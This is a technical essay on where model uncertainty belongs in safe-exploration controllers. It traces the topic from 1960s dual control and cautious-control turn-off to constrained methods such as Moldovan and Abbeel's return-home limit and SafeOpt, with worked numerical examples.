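# Keeping Model Uncertainty Out of the Control Objective in Safe Exploration

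## Where uncertainty can enter a learning controller

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by acting without causing unacceptable harm. A robot that learns to walk by walking does not know at the start what many of its movements will do, and it can find out only by trying some of them. Its designer has to decide how this uncertainty should affect its behaviour. The designer can make the robot avoid whatever it does not yet understand, or keep its objective unchanged and use the uncertainty only to decide what to try next. Control engineers have argued over versions of this choice since the 1960s, and designers of safe-exploration algorithms in 2026 still make it differently.

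Most of the recent work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. Each action earns a numerical reward, and the agent's control objective is the expected total reward, which it tries to maximise. Many agents also learn a model, a function fitted to past experience that predicts what follows from a given action in a given state, so that they can try a policy in simulation first. Safety adds a second number, a cost, and a limit on its expected total. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in a widely used form: find the policy π that maximises R(π, f\*) subject to C(π, f\*) ≤ d, where f\* is the true behaviour of the world, R and C are the expected totals of reward and cost, and d is the limit. The agent does not know f\*, but it must satisfy the limit in every episode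 of learning. Without prior knowledge, nobody could certify any policy as safe, so the paper assumes that the agent can identify at least one safe policy from the start.

### Measuring ignorance

Uncertainty can be aleatoric, meaning randomness in the world itself, or epistemic, meaning it stems from a lack of data and can be reduced with more. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes et al., 2023) describes a toy world in which a cube must cross lava by one of three bridges. Random gusts sweep the middle bridge, and practice cannot make them predictable, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. The lower bridge has no walls, which makes it dangerous chiefly for an agent that has not yet learned to steer, so the danger there comes largely from epistemic uncertainty. The dispute over where to put uncertainty concerns the epistemic kind.

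A common way to measure it is to train several models and see how much they disagree. Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, start each model from different random weights and feed it the data in a different order. If model i predicts a total reward Gᵢ, the estimate is the mean μ = (1/M) Σ Gᵢ over the M models, and the uncertainty is the variance σ² = (1/M) Σ (Gᵢ − μ)². Four models that predict 4, 4, 10 and 10 give an estimate of 7 with a standard deviation of 3. The measure is rough. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that ensemble variance in practice blends the two kinds of uncertainty. A worse problem is that models that share a mistake agree with each other, so low disagreement doesn't prove they are accurate.

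A Gaussian process does the same job with a single probability distribution over functions. The designer supplies a kernel κ(z, z′), which fixes how strongly the values at two inputs z and z′ go together. After some observations with noise variance s², the remaining variance at z is

σ²(z) = κ(z, z) − **κ**(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ **κ**(z),

where **κ**(z) lists the kernel values between z and the inputs visited so far, and K lists those among the visited inputs themselves. The observed outcomes appear nowhere in the formula. Only the places the agent has been to matter, and a place that it never visits, and that resembles nothing it has visited, keeps its starting variance for good. In the simplest case, n visits to one spot turn a starting variance σ₀² into 1/(1/σ₀² + n/s²). Under assumptions about how smooth the world is, Vignola and colleagues use a known bound: with high probability the truth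 lies everywhere within β × σ(z) of the estimate, for a computable β. The models inside that band are the plausible ones.

### Four places to put it

Uncertainty can enter the objective directly, as a penalty or a bonus. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes a family of methods that subtract λ times an uncertainty measure in each value update, where λ sets the degree of pessimism. *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (2021) penalises model uncertainty in a planner's objective as a proxy for risk. A bonus adds the uncertainty term instead of subtracting it. *EUBRL* (2025) gives the usual form, reward plus η times an exploration bonus, and then proposes its own variant, which also puts epistemic uncertainty in the objective.

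Uncertainty can also tighten the safety constraint, so that a policy must keep its cost under d in every plausible model, not just the most likely one. It can also affect which data the agent collects. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which trains a controller for power networks, the agent assembles a short list of feasible actions at each training step and executes the one with the highest estimated return plus a multiple of its epistemic uncertainty. That multiple shrinks as training goes on. Finally, uncertainty can determine when a different policy takes over. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the controller adds up model uncertainty along a trajectory and hands control to a safe prior policy before the sum grows too large. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) describes such fallbacks more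 generally as default actions that give up peak performance for predictable results.

Real designs mix these. Vlastelica and colleagues' planner adds to its task cost a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty, a bonus for epistemic uncertainty, and a large penalty for any plan whose predicted chance of violating a safety limit is too high. They call exploration and risk-awareness "semantically different objectives" but include both in one sum. How to classify a bonus depends on which policy it shapes. If it shapes only a policy that collects data, and another policy without the bonus does the task, the bonus is a data rule.

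Three positions follow.

| Position | Reward objective | Safety limit | Choice of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full separation | best estimate | best estimate | uses uncertainty |
| Separation with a safety constraint | best estimate | worst plausible case | uses uncertainty |
| Uncertainty in the objective | estimate minus (or plus) a multiple of the deviation | varies | often no separate rule |

A fallback switch belongs with the middle row because it restricts what the agent may try without changing what it maximises. Certainty equivalence means choosing a policy as if the best estimate were exactly right.

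### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot makes the same trip every day. The known route is worth 5. A new route has an estimated worth of 7 with a standard deviation of 3, and the robot scores each route by its mean minus k times its standard deviation. With k = 1 the new route scores 4, so the robot takes the old one. It learns nothing about the new route by doing so, so the score is still 4 the next day and it makes the same choice. Any k above 2/3 has this effect. If the new route is in fact worth 7, the robot loses 2 a day for as long as it runs.

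The robot would need very little experience to get unstuck. Suppose the value of a single trip also has a standard deviation of 3. By the formula for repeated visits, two trips that average 7 would cut the estimate's standard deviation from 3 to about 1.7 and raise the score to 5.3, but the robot never makes them.

For one trip, k = 1 might be sensible. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the route has about an 84 per cent chance of exceeding a worth of the mean minus one standard deviation, and Simeone's notes treat this sort of quantile as the proper target for a risk-averse agent. But that agent acts only once, while the robot acts every day, and its caution on one day determines what it will know the next.

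The phrase "pessimism trap" comes from the philosopher Jennifer Morton's *Resisting Pessimism Traps* (2022). Morton drew on education research to describe how members of marginalised groups reasonably give up ambitious goals, and so add to the discouraging evidence facing those who come after them. *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2024) lists five features from Morton's account. Three of them apply to the robot: there is a decent alternative, trying is risky, and not trying never corrects the pessimistic view. The long investment and the strong evidence of failure among similar people do not apply.

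Removing the penalty is not always enough to make the robot find the better route. Suppose the estimate for the new route is now 4, still with a deviation of 3, and its true worth is 8. A robot with k = 0 compares 4 with 5 and stays on its current route, just as the pessimist does. To find the better route, it needs a rule for gathering data, such as adding the deviation instead of subtracting it. That rule scores the new route at 7, so the robot tries it. One trip with a value of 8 raises the estimate to 6, and the k = 0 policy then prefers the new route. The penalised policy with k = 1 would also prefer it after three such trips, but something else would have to make the robot take them. The robot therefore stays stuck on the worse route only if it has a penalty or a low estimate for the better one, and its only data come from following its own preferences.

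Random trial also works to a limited extent. Under the ε-greedy rule, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents among the basic methods, the agent follows its best estimate except on a fraction ε of steps, when it picks at random. With ε = 0.1, a robot choosing between its usual route and a new one takes the new one on about one trip in twenty. Because the rule doesn't depend on uncertainty, the robot keeps making these detours long after it has nothing left to learn.

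Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, prove the same thing for a small sequential problem. A safe action gives a reward of c at every step and reveals nothing. An exploratory action gives no reward but reveals whether the world is good or bad. A further step then leads to a reward of 1 at every step in the good world and 0 in the bad one, though in either world the agent can choose to receive c at every step instead. With c = 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and a probability of 0.6 that the world is good, staying safe is worth 5. Exploring is worth 4.5 to an agent that scores uncertain outcomes by a low quantile, and 4.86 to one that plans on the average of the two worlds, so both keep choosing the safe action. In the good world, the low-quantile agent's regret, the reward it loses against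 the best policy, grows in proportion to time. Song and colleagues call this a "self-confirming trap".

An agent whose plan accounts for what it will have learned after one step values exploring at 6.66, and chooses to explore. The other two agents don't count this information as part of what exploring yields.

If the new route carries a risk of irreversible damage, the bonus becomes a liability, because it sends the robot there when it knows least. Song and colleagues also give an example of this failure. The discount factor and safe reward are the same as before, but a risky action now leads to a reward of 1 per step forever with probability 0.9, and a loss of 2 per step forever with probability 0.1. An agent that plans on the average values the risky action at 6.3 and the safe one at 5, so it takes the risk. One time in ten, it ends up 23 worse off than if it had stayed, in a state it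 can't leave and where more data can't help.

This is what the safety limit is for. Suppose the estimated chance of wrecking the robot on the new route is 1 per cent, with a deviation of 2 percentage points, and the owner tolerates 2 per cent. Under full separation, the agent compares only the estimate with the limit, so it can take the trip. Under separation with a safety constraint, it adds the deviation to the estimate, gets 3 per cent, and cannot take the trip until other evidence, such as a survey or a slow drive along the first stretch, brings the figure down. The pessimism trap remains, since a harmless route may stay closed for good, but it now affects only options whose harm the agent cannot rule out, not those whose worth is merely unknown.

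*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents on a choice between two arms in a world that may or may not contain a trap. One agent guards against the dangerous kind of world without assigning it a probability. When the world was relatively safe, that agent had substantially higher regret than ordinary Bayesian agents.

### The argument in premises

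There seems to be no canonical statement of the separation position. Its parts come from adaptive control, research on exploration and safe learning. Seyde and colleagues come closest to an explicit version by training two policies side by side. An acquisition policy gathers the data by maximising mean plus β times deviation, with β above zero, while an evaluation policy maximises the mean alone. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) describes the same division as a common tactic, with one policy "solely responsible for data collection". *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) gives a practical reason for it. When an agent learns the value of reward separately from the value of exploring, the value of reward has a fixed target and is easier to learn. None of these works is mainly about safety. Vignola and colleagues come closer to the version with a constraint,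 since their policy stays greedy as long as its trajectories are informative enough.

Put together, the argument runs:

1. Epistemic uncertainty about an option falls only when the agent obtains data that bear on it.
2. The agent can go on obtaining data, and its own behaviour determines which.
3. An objective that penalises uncertainty steers the agent away from the data that would remove the uncertainty.
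4. A policy chosen on the best estimate does well once the data are good, and acting on a wrong estimate exposes the error.
5. Mistakes made while gathering data are recoverable, or a separate limit keeps the unrecoverable ones rare enough.

Uncertainty should therefore affect the choice of data, and perhaps the safety limit, but not the objective. Full separation requires the first half of premise 5, while separation with a safety constraint requires only the second half.

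Premise 2 does not hold in offline learning. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that an online agent can explore to collect more samples, whereas an offline agent has a fixed dataset. Since an offline policy cannot collect the missing experience, penalizing uncertainty does not reduce the information it gets.

Song and colleagues dispute premise 3 and explicitly decline to treat robustness and exploration as separate mechanisms. They score each option by a quantile of its uncertain value, so that a low quantile acts as a penalty and a high one as a bonus. The quantile rises over time, faster for options with few visits. With their sensitivity parameter set to 1, an option with an average number of visits is scored at about the 0.47 quantile in the hundredth episode, and one with a fifth as many visits at about 0.89. Total regret then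 grows roughly with the square root of time. This schedule does address the trap, but it works by turning the penalty into a bonus, so they still concede that a fixed penalty fails. They also prove that a fixed penalty shrinks as data accumulate, but only on the assumption that the policy keeps visiting the states and actions in question, which the trapped robot does not do.

*SHAPO* (2026) challenges the same premise in a different way. It favours policies whose behaviour changes little when their parameters change slightly, treating sensitivity to such changes as a sign of limited data. *SHAPO* argues that safer updates produce cleaner data in risky regions, so the conservatism decreases on its own. Premise 3 does not apply to a planner that accounts for its own future learning, like the one that valued exploring at 6.66. Control theorists knew of such planners long before they knew how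 to compute them at scale.

The objection to premise 4 is model exploitation. A policy search selects the policy with the highest predicted score, which is often one the model overestimates. If a hundred untried routes are each worth 5 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3, the highest estimate will be about 12.5. An agent that can drive that route will discover the error in a few trips, but one that can't, or that has millions of policies to choose from and time for only a few trials, may never discover it.

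The possibility of irreversible harm is an objection to premise 5. A separate limit helps only if there is evidence of where the danger is before the disaster happens, and for some dangers there may be none.

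## Cautious controllers that stop learning, 1960 to 1996

Control theorists generally credit Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet engineer, with the idea of a controller that plans for its own learning. In two papers published in 1960, he set out what he called dual control. An action both moves the system towards its target and produces a response that shows how the system works. Control should therefore be "directing as well as investigating", as Åström put it in *Adaptive Control* (2020).

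These two aims conflict because good control needs small signals and good estimation needs large ones. Ritschel, in the lecture *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2026), calls this the "fundamental paradox of adaptive control". For example, a heating system that holds a room at exactly 20 degrees with tiny corrections produces almost no data about what the heater does at full power. Switching the heater between off and full power would produce plenty of data but make the room unpleasant.

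### The cautious rule

The simplest version of the problem has one unknown number. A controller chooses an input u and observes an output y = bu + e, where b is the gain (how strongly the output responds to the input) and e is random noise with variance s². It wants y to be close to a target w. It doesn't know b, but it has an estimate m with variance p. The expected squared error is

E(y − w)² = (mu − w)² + pu² + s².

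The first term is the error the controller would make if its estimate were exactly right. The second comes from epistemic uncertainty, and it grows with the square of the input because a large input magnifies any mistake in the estimate. Nothing can be done about the third. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2m(mu − w) + 2pu = 0, so the best input is

u = mw/(m² + p).

Engineers call this cautious control. Certainty equivalence ignores the second term and gives u = w/m. The cautious input is the certainty-equivalent input multiplied by m²/(m² + p), which approaches 1 as p shrinks, so the two rules agree once the data are good. Åström (2018), in *Adaptive Control*, derives the same pair of rules for a slightly different system.

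The penalty pu² results from averaging the squared error over the plausible values of b, not from a designer adding it. For a single trial, it gives exactly the right amount of caution.

With w = 1, p = 0.5 and an estimate of m = 0.5, the cautious input is 0.67 and the certainty-equivalent input is 2. Excluding noise, their expected losses are 0.67 and 2, compared with 1 for an input of zero. With m = 0.1, the inputs are 0.2 and 10, and the expected losses are 0.98 and 50. Certainty equivalence does worse than doing nothing whenever the estimate's standard deviation is larger than the estimate. Åström warns that dividing by an estimated gain is "very bad".

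### How caution turns itself off

So far the cautious rule looks plainly better. Its weakness appears on the second trial. After an input u, the variance of the estimate falls from p to

p′ = s²p/(s² + u²p), which is the same as 1/p′ = 1/p + u²/s².

The information gained from a trial is therefore proportional to u². One input of 10 gives as much information as 2,500 inputs of 0.2, and an input of zero gives none.

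Suppose the true gain is 0.5, so that the right input is 2. The estimate starts at 0.1 with p = 0.5, and the noise variance is 1, but to keep the arithmetic simple, the noise happens to be zero on every trial. The certainty-equivalent controller applies 10, gets an output of 5 instead of 1, and incurs a loss of 16. That trial moves its estimate to 0.49, so its next input is 2.03. The cautious controller applies 0.20, then 0.21, and does not reach an input of 1 until the thirteenth trial. Its losses still add up to about 8, half of what the other controller lost on the first trial, so a cautious controller can learn slowly and still keep its total loss low when the gain is constant.

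If the gain drifts, however, each trial adds some variance to p. A cautious input can lower p by at most m²w²/s² per trial, which is 0.01 in this example. If the drift adds a variance of 0.05 per trial and the estimate stays near 0.1, p rises from 0.50 to 0.54 and then 0.58, and the input falls from 0.196 to 0.182 and then 0.169. The smaller input yields less information, so p rises further and the input shrinks again, until the controller does almost nothing. A chance measurement error may push the estimate away from zero and restart the controller, but nothing in the rule makes this happen.

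This is the turn-off phenomenon, a name in use by 1971, when Wittenmark wrote *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*, a report from the Lund Institute of Technology in Sweden. It is a pessimism trap in which the agent gradually stops acting instead of choosing a familiar alternative. In *Turn-off Reduction for the Cautious Regulator* (1978), Sternby wrote that the cautious regulator seems to work well in many cases but that turn-off is a serious drawback. According to Ritschel, cautious control suits systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, but is generally unsuitable for time-varying systems. Turn-off usually occurs when the gain or the control signal is small.

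### One weight, three controllers

The cautious and certainty-equivalent rules are two settings of one formula. Suppose the controller minimises (mu − w)² − ρpu², where ρ is a weight that the designer chooses. The solution is

u = mw/(m² − ρp).

Ritschel gives a more general form of this formula, with a parameter ρ. Setting ρ = −1 gives the cautious controller, and ρ = 0 gives the certainty-equivalent one. A positive ρ gives an active learner, which uses a larger input than the certainty-equivalent controller because larger inputs are more informative. For w = 1, m = 1 and p = 0.5, the input is 0.67 with ρ = −1, 1 with ρ = 0, and 1.33 with ρ = 0.5. In modern terms, ρ determines whether the objective contains a penalty for uncertainty, no uncertainty term, or a bonus for uncertainty.

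The bonus can make the best input infinite. If m is 0.5 instead of 1 and ρ = 0.5, the denominator is zero, and the reward for information outweighs the penalty for any error, however large. The formula therefore fails when the estimate is poor, which is when probing would be most useful, so a designer who uses it needs to cap the input.

In *Risk-Sensitive Dual Control*, Dey and Moore (1997) compared a baseline controller equivalent to ρ = −0.5, halfway between caution and certainty equivalence, with a more pessimistic one that gave extra weight to large losses. When the simulated system's gain fluctuated with four times the variance that both controllers assumed, the more pessimistic controller had the lower cost. This supports the opposing case, because the danger came from a model error that the controllers' uncertainty estimates did not include. Dey and Moore had no general rule for choosing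 how pessimistic to be.

Engineers also found ways to prevent or limit turn-off without computing an optimal plan. One is to apply a minimum input whenever the cautious rule gives a smaller one, keeping the same direction. Ritschel notes that this doesn't prevent turn-off but does disturb the system when turn-off happens. Another is to require the variance to fall by a set fraction on each trial. In the example with m = 0.1 and p = 0.5, halving the variance takes an input of 1.41, compared with 0.2 under the cautious rule and 10 under the certainty-equivalent rule. A third method adds a small test signal, such as a random sequence of pushes in either direction, to the controller's chosen input. A fourth adds a term to the loss that reflects the quality of the next estimate. Wittenmark (2002) observes in *Adaptive dual control* that many of these schemes start from the cautious controller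 and add probing.

The first three are rules for gathering data that override or disturb the controller's choice without changing its objective, so they resemble the later separation position. The fourth includes uncertainty in the objective.

### What a probe is worth

None of these methods works out how much probing is worthwhile, which requires counting the benefit to later trials. Suppose m = 0, so the controller has no idea whether a positive input raises or lowers the output, with p = 0.5, w = 1 and a noise variance of 1 as before. The cautious input is zero, which yields no information, so the controller keeps choosing it and loses 1 on every trial. A single input of 1 would raise the expected loss on that trial by pu² = 0.5, but the improved estimate would cut the expected loss on each later trial from 1 to about 0.76. The total saving is 0.48 over two later trials and 0.73 over three,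 so the probe is worthwhile only if at least three trials remain after it.

Dey and Moore explain that researchers adopted the one-step objective to avoid the computation that a longer horizon requires, and gave up probing as a result. A full dual controller makes this comparison for every possible input and every remaining trial. It works backwards from the last trial, where the cautious rule is optimal because no later decision can use the information. The calculation has to cover every state of knowledge the controller might have, as well as every state of the system. This is manageable for a single unknown gain, where Åström reduces the problem to two numbers and solves it on a grid of 128 by 128 points. With six unknown parameters, the estimates alone have 6 means and 21 variances and covariances, which is too many for any grid to cover.

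Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, computed the optimal rule for an integrator, a system whose output accumulates its inputs. According to Åström's *Adaptive Control* (1987), the optimal rule stays close to the cautious one when the output is far from its target. The cautious input is already large in that case, so it produces information. When the estimate is poor and the error is moderate, the optimal rule acts more strongly than either the cautious or the certainty-equivalent controller. In one simulation the gain changed sign halfway through, which no controller with fixed settings could have handled. The dual controller handled it with little difficulty. It began probing well before the sign changed, and switched back and forth between caution and probing as the gain passed through zero. Cervin (1998), in *Dual Control of an Integrator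 Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, later approximated the optimal rule with a neural network for an integrator whose gain varied over time. The approximation performed much better than both the cautious and the certainty-equivalent controllers.

### Caution against probing in 10,000 runs

In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) tried to measure how often probing matters in practice by splitting the expected cost of an action into three parts. The deterministic part is the cost if all predictions are correct. The caution part is the cost of present uncertainty and future disturbances, which the action can raise or lower. The probing part is the cost of the uncertainty that will remain when later decisions are made, which an informative action lowers. The controller chooses the action that minimises the sum.

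They tested this on a two-period system, x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k) + c + v(k), where x should stay near zero, b is the unknown gain, c is a known constant that pushes x away from zero, and v is noise. The cost is half the weighted sum of the squared deviations and squared inputs. For each first input, they ran 10,000 simulations. In each one, they drew a true gain from the controller's prior beliefs, applied the first input, updated the estimate, and applied the cautious rule in the second period. They then searched over first inputs to find the best one.

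They compared the optimum with their own probing controller and four others. One was certainty-equivalent. Another was purely cautious, taking account of present uncertainty but not of future learning. The other two were learning controllers by MacRae and Chow. The table gives three of their seven cases, which show the range of results. Each cell gives the average cost, with the first input in brackets.

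| Case | Certainty equivalence | Caution only | Probing controller | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II: estimated gain −0.5 | 17.18 (5.30) | 12.53 (2.69) | 12.65 (2.00) | 12.50 (2.46) |
| IV: estimated gain 0 | 24.10 (0) | 24.10 (0) | 18.70 (2.40) | 17.60 (1.67) |
| VII: first deviation costs nothing | 0.656 (0.34) | 0.633 (0.49) | 0.681 (0.08) | 0.605 (0.85) |

Caution works well in Case II. The gain estimate is −0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The certainty-equivalent controller applies more than twice the optimal input, and its cost is 37 per cent above the optimum. The purely cautious controller comes within 0.3 per cent of the optimal cost without planning to learn, and the probing controller does slightly worse than the cautious one.

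In Case IV the gain is as uncertain as before, but its estimate is zero. Any input is as likely to make things worse as better, so four of the five controllers (certainty equivalence, cautious, MacRae's and Chow's) choose zero, for an expected cost of 24.10. The optimal input of 1.67 raises the expected cost of the first period by about 1 but lowers that of the second by about 7.5, because the controller then has a fair idea of which direction to push. The probing controller uses a larger input than the optimum but still achieves most of this reduction.

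Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that caution dominates probing in every case except IV. They attributed the purely cautious controller's good performance to the short horizon and to accidental learning, since any input chosen for control also reveals something about the gain. Case VII is less clear than their conclusion suggests. In that case the first-period deviation carries no weight, so the only penalty on an experiment is for the size of the input, and the optimal first input is two and a half times the certainty-equivalent one. None of the five controllers found this input, and Bar-Shalom and Tse's own controller did worst, choosing an input close to zero.

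A two-period problem is a poor test of probing because a probe can improve only one later decision. The example with m = 0 above needed three periods. Bar-Shalom and Tse recognised this and called for tests over longer horizons, but computing time was the main obstacle.

### Stalling without caution

While theorists worked on dual control, industry adopted certainty equivalence. The self-tuning regulator, which Åström and Wittenmark described in 1973, re-estimates its model at each step and redesigns its controls to match. According to Åström, one such regulator raised the output of an ore crusher in northern Sweden by 15 per cent, and another cut a ship's fuel consumption by 3 per cent. Both systems had plenty of natural disturbance, and engineers already had a workable controller for each.

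They could also fail to learn. Åström gives an example in which the true system is y(t) = 0.9y(t−1) + 0.5u(t−1) + noise, and the controller always applies u = −0.2y. Substituting the second equation into the first gives y(t) = 0.8y(t−1) + noise. The data fit the true coefficients of 0.9 and 0.5, but they fit 0.8 and 0 equally well, which would mean the input has no effect. More data collected under the same control rule can't distinguish the two models. Engineers therefore add a test signal when normal operation is too uniform, which is the simplest form of full separation. Since 2018, researchers have proved how well certainty equivalence with an added test signal performs on some systems.

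Economists found the same difficulty in pricing. Suppose a shop doesn't know whether it will sell 56 − 7P or 36 − 3P units at price P, and thinks the first formula is 30 per cent likely to be true. Expected sales are then 42 − 4.2P, and the price that maximises expected revenue is 5. At that price both formulas predict sales of 21. The shop sells about 21 units, learns nothing, and charges 5 again the next day, although the best price is 4 if the first formula is true and 6 if the second is. The shop has no aversion to uncertainty, but it stays at the wrong price because the price that looks best happens to be one where sales can't show which formula is true.

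A shop that valued information would at some point try another price, but it still might never learn which price is best. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that this is true even of a seller who experiments optimally. The paper treated the seller's prices as the levers of a slot machine with unknown payoffs. A test costs money today and pays off later, and the seller discounts later profits. After an unlucky run of sales at the better price, another test may no longer be worth its cost, and the seller then settles on the worse price for good.

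Rothschild's result implies that the pessimism trap does not by itself show that an agent was wrong to stop learning, because getting the remaining information may sacrifice more reward than the information would bring. The cautious controller errs by never comparing the two. The case against it is therefore strongest when the agent will run for a long time and tests sacrifice little reward.

### A pole that must not fall

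Most of these examples measure failure by squared error or lost revenue, which later success can make up for. Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996) considers systems that can fail catastrophically while they learn. Its motivating example is a production line whose operators run it conservatively and have data on only a small range of settings. They want the line to respond faster but can't risk losing much production to find out how.

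The test was a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. The controller had to move the cart to a target as quickly as possible without dropping the pole, which carried a penalty of one million. A simple linear controller, built from 20 data points, could balance the pole and bring the cart in from 10 units away, but it crashed from further out. Schneider used it to collect 50 data points near the target and fitted a more flexible model to them. A planner that treated this model as accurate succeeded from 12 units away, only slightly better than the linear controller, and crashed from further out. This was a case of model exploitation, because the path that the model rated best went through pole angles and speeds far from any in the data, where its predictions were wrong.

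The cautious planner used the same 50 points, but it averaged each action's cost over the range of outcomes possible under the model. That range widens away from the data, and where it included a fallen pole, the penalty greatly raised the action's average cost. Starting 17 units from the target, the planner kept the pole within 0.13 radians (about 7 degrees) of vertical and overshot rather than brake hard. Schneider added the data from each run to the model before planning the next. The pole never fell, and the cost dropped from 12,393 on the first trial to 7,114 on the second and 6,270 on the third.

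The cautious controller kept learning here because of several features of the task. At 17 units from the target, each time step added a penalty of 289, so even a cautious plan had to move the cart, and moving it produced data. The model predicted motion from the pole's angle and speed and the force on the cart, so what it learned at one point on the track applied everywhere else. Each run also made the predictions more certain slightly beyond the angles and speeds it had visited, which allowed the next plan to go a little further. The physics of the cart did not drift, so old data stayed valid. The delivery robot already has a decent known route, so it faces no similar pressure to gather new data, and a controller with a drifting gain cannot rely on old data.

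Schneider saw no significant improvement after the third trial. The experiment doesn't show whether 6,270 was close to the best possible cost or whether caution had stalled learning at a mediocre one, because there was no optimum to compare it with. The planner treated the model's errors at successive steps as independent, although Schneider acknowledged that they were highly correlated. Correlated errors add up along a path instead of tending to cancel, so the planner probably underestimated the risk of a long excursion.

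The size of the penalty also affects whether uncertainty belongs in the objective or in a constraint. A 1 per cent chance of dropping the pole added 10,000 to a plan's expected cost, about as much as an entire run. Uncertainty about ordinary performance was tiny by comparison, so the planner was cautious almost entirely about crashing. Keeping uncertainty out of the objective and using it only in a safety constraint might have produced much the same behaviour. Schneider expected simpler and more aggressive algorithms to do better if there were no disasters to avoid.

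## Expanding a region known to be safe, 2011 to 2020

Schneider's planner kept its pole upright because a fall added a penalty of one million to the objective it was minimising. From 2011, several groups replaced this penalty with a constraint. An agent could pursue any reward or information, but only through actions that looked safe even on a pessimistic reading of its data.

### Being able to return

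Moldovan and Abbeel proposed this division in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, a 2011 workshop paper. They argued that safe exploration needs two objectives, an exploration objective to maximise and a safety objective to constrain, whereas earlier methods for safety or for exploration had optimised only one.

A longer paper with the same title, by Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), defined safety as the ability to get back. Most exploration algorithms assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, but a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot. Their agent solves this problem:

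maximise E[Σ (r + ξ)] subject to Pr(return home) ≥ δ.

Here r is the reward, ξ is a bonus for poorly known moves, and δ is a safety level that the user chooses. If someone recalls the agent at a random moment, a return policy must bring it home with probability at least δ, averaged over all the worlds the agent considers possible. The same return policy must be used in all of them. If the way back is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another, a way back exists in both, but the agent doesn't know which to take.

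The best estimate is not enough for checking this limit. Suppose a rover can drive down into a crater, and the slope out is either climbable or not, with equal probability. Under a model that averages the two cases, each attempt to climb has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get out eventually. In fact, the rover has a 50 per cent chance of never getting out.

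Checking the exact limit is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter limit that is easy to compute. Their method plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about each move. For a slope that is climbable with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt. This doubles the estimated chance of getting stranded, so the estimated chance of getting home becomes 1 − 2(1 − p), which is 0.6 when p = 0.8 and zero when p = 0.5.

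They tested the method on a simulated rover that explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. Its score was the reduction in the entropy of its height map, which measures how much uncertainty it removed. Without a safety limit, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. With the limit δ set to 0.98, it scored 7,680, rising to 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. A limit of 0.98 that relied on the average model did as badly as no limit.

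That last result counts against full separation, which checks the safety limit on the best estimate. Pessimism also reduced the information gathered, with the strictest of the three limits yielding about a fifth as much as the loosest. These scores come from one stretch of terrain, so the best setting elsewhere could be quite different. The design moves pessimism into the constraint but keeps the bonus ξ in the objective, so it isn't a clean case of separation with a safety constraint.

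Moldovan and Abbeel also argued that safety is a property of policies rather than states, because a safe plan and an unsafe one can pass through the same state. The work that came next certified single options, which is easier. Algorithms since 2024 certify whole policies.

### How SafeOpt works

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) avoided the problem of getting back to safety by studying trials that don't affect one another, as when a therapist chooses a pattern of electrical stimulation for an injured spinal cord. An unknown function f(x) gives the score of option x, and every option tried must score at least h. The agent starts with a few options it knows are safe and a known number L, the maximum rate at which the score can change with the distance d between two options.

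Their algorithm, SafeOpt, repeats five steps:

1. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far and computes a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) for each option, at the estimate minus and plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Bounds may tighten from one round to the next but never loosen.
2. It certifies an option x′ if some option x that it has already certified satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Even if x is as bad as the data allow and the score falls as fast as it can, x′ is still safe.
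3. It finds the certified options that could enlarge the set. These are the ones for which u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside it, so that a good result at x might certify x′.
4. It finds the certified options that could be the best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set.
5. From these two groups it tries the option with the widest bounds, u(x) − l(x).

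Suppose there are five stimulation settings, numbered 1 to 5, with neighbours one unit apart, L = 1 and h = 1. SafeOpt has certified the first three.

| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Could enlarge the set | Could be the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 | no | yes |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | yes | no |

SafeOpt tries setting 3, although setting 1 is already known to be better. If the result narrows the bounds on setting 3 to 2.1 and 2.5, setting 4 must score at least 1.1, so SafeOpt can certify it as safe. Setting 4 might score as much as 3.5, and setting 5 might score even higher.

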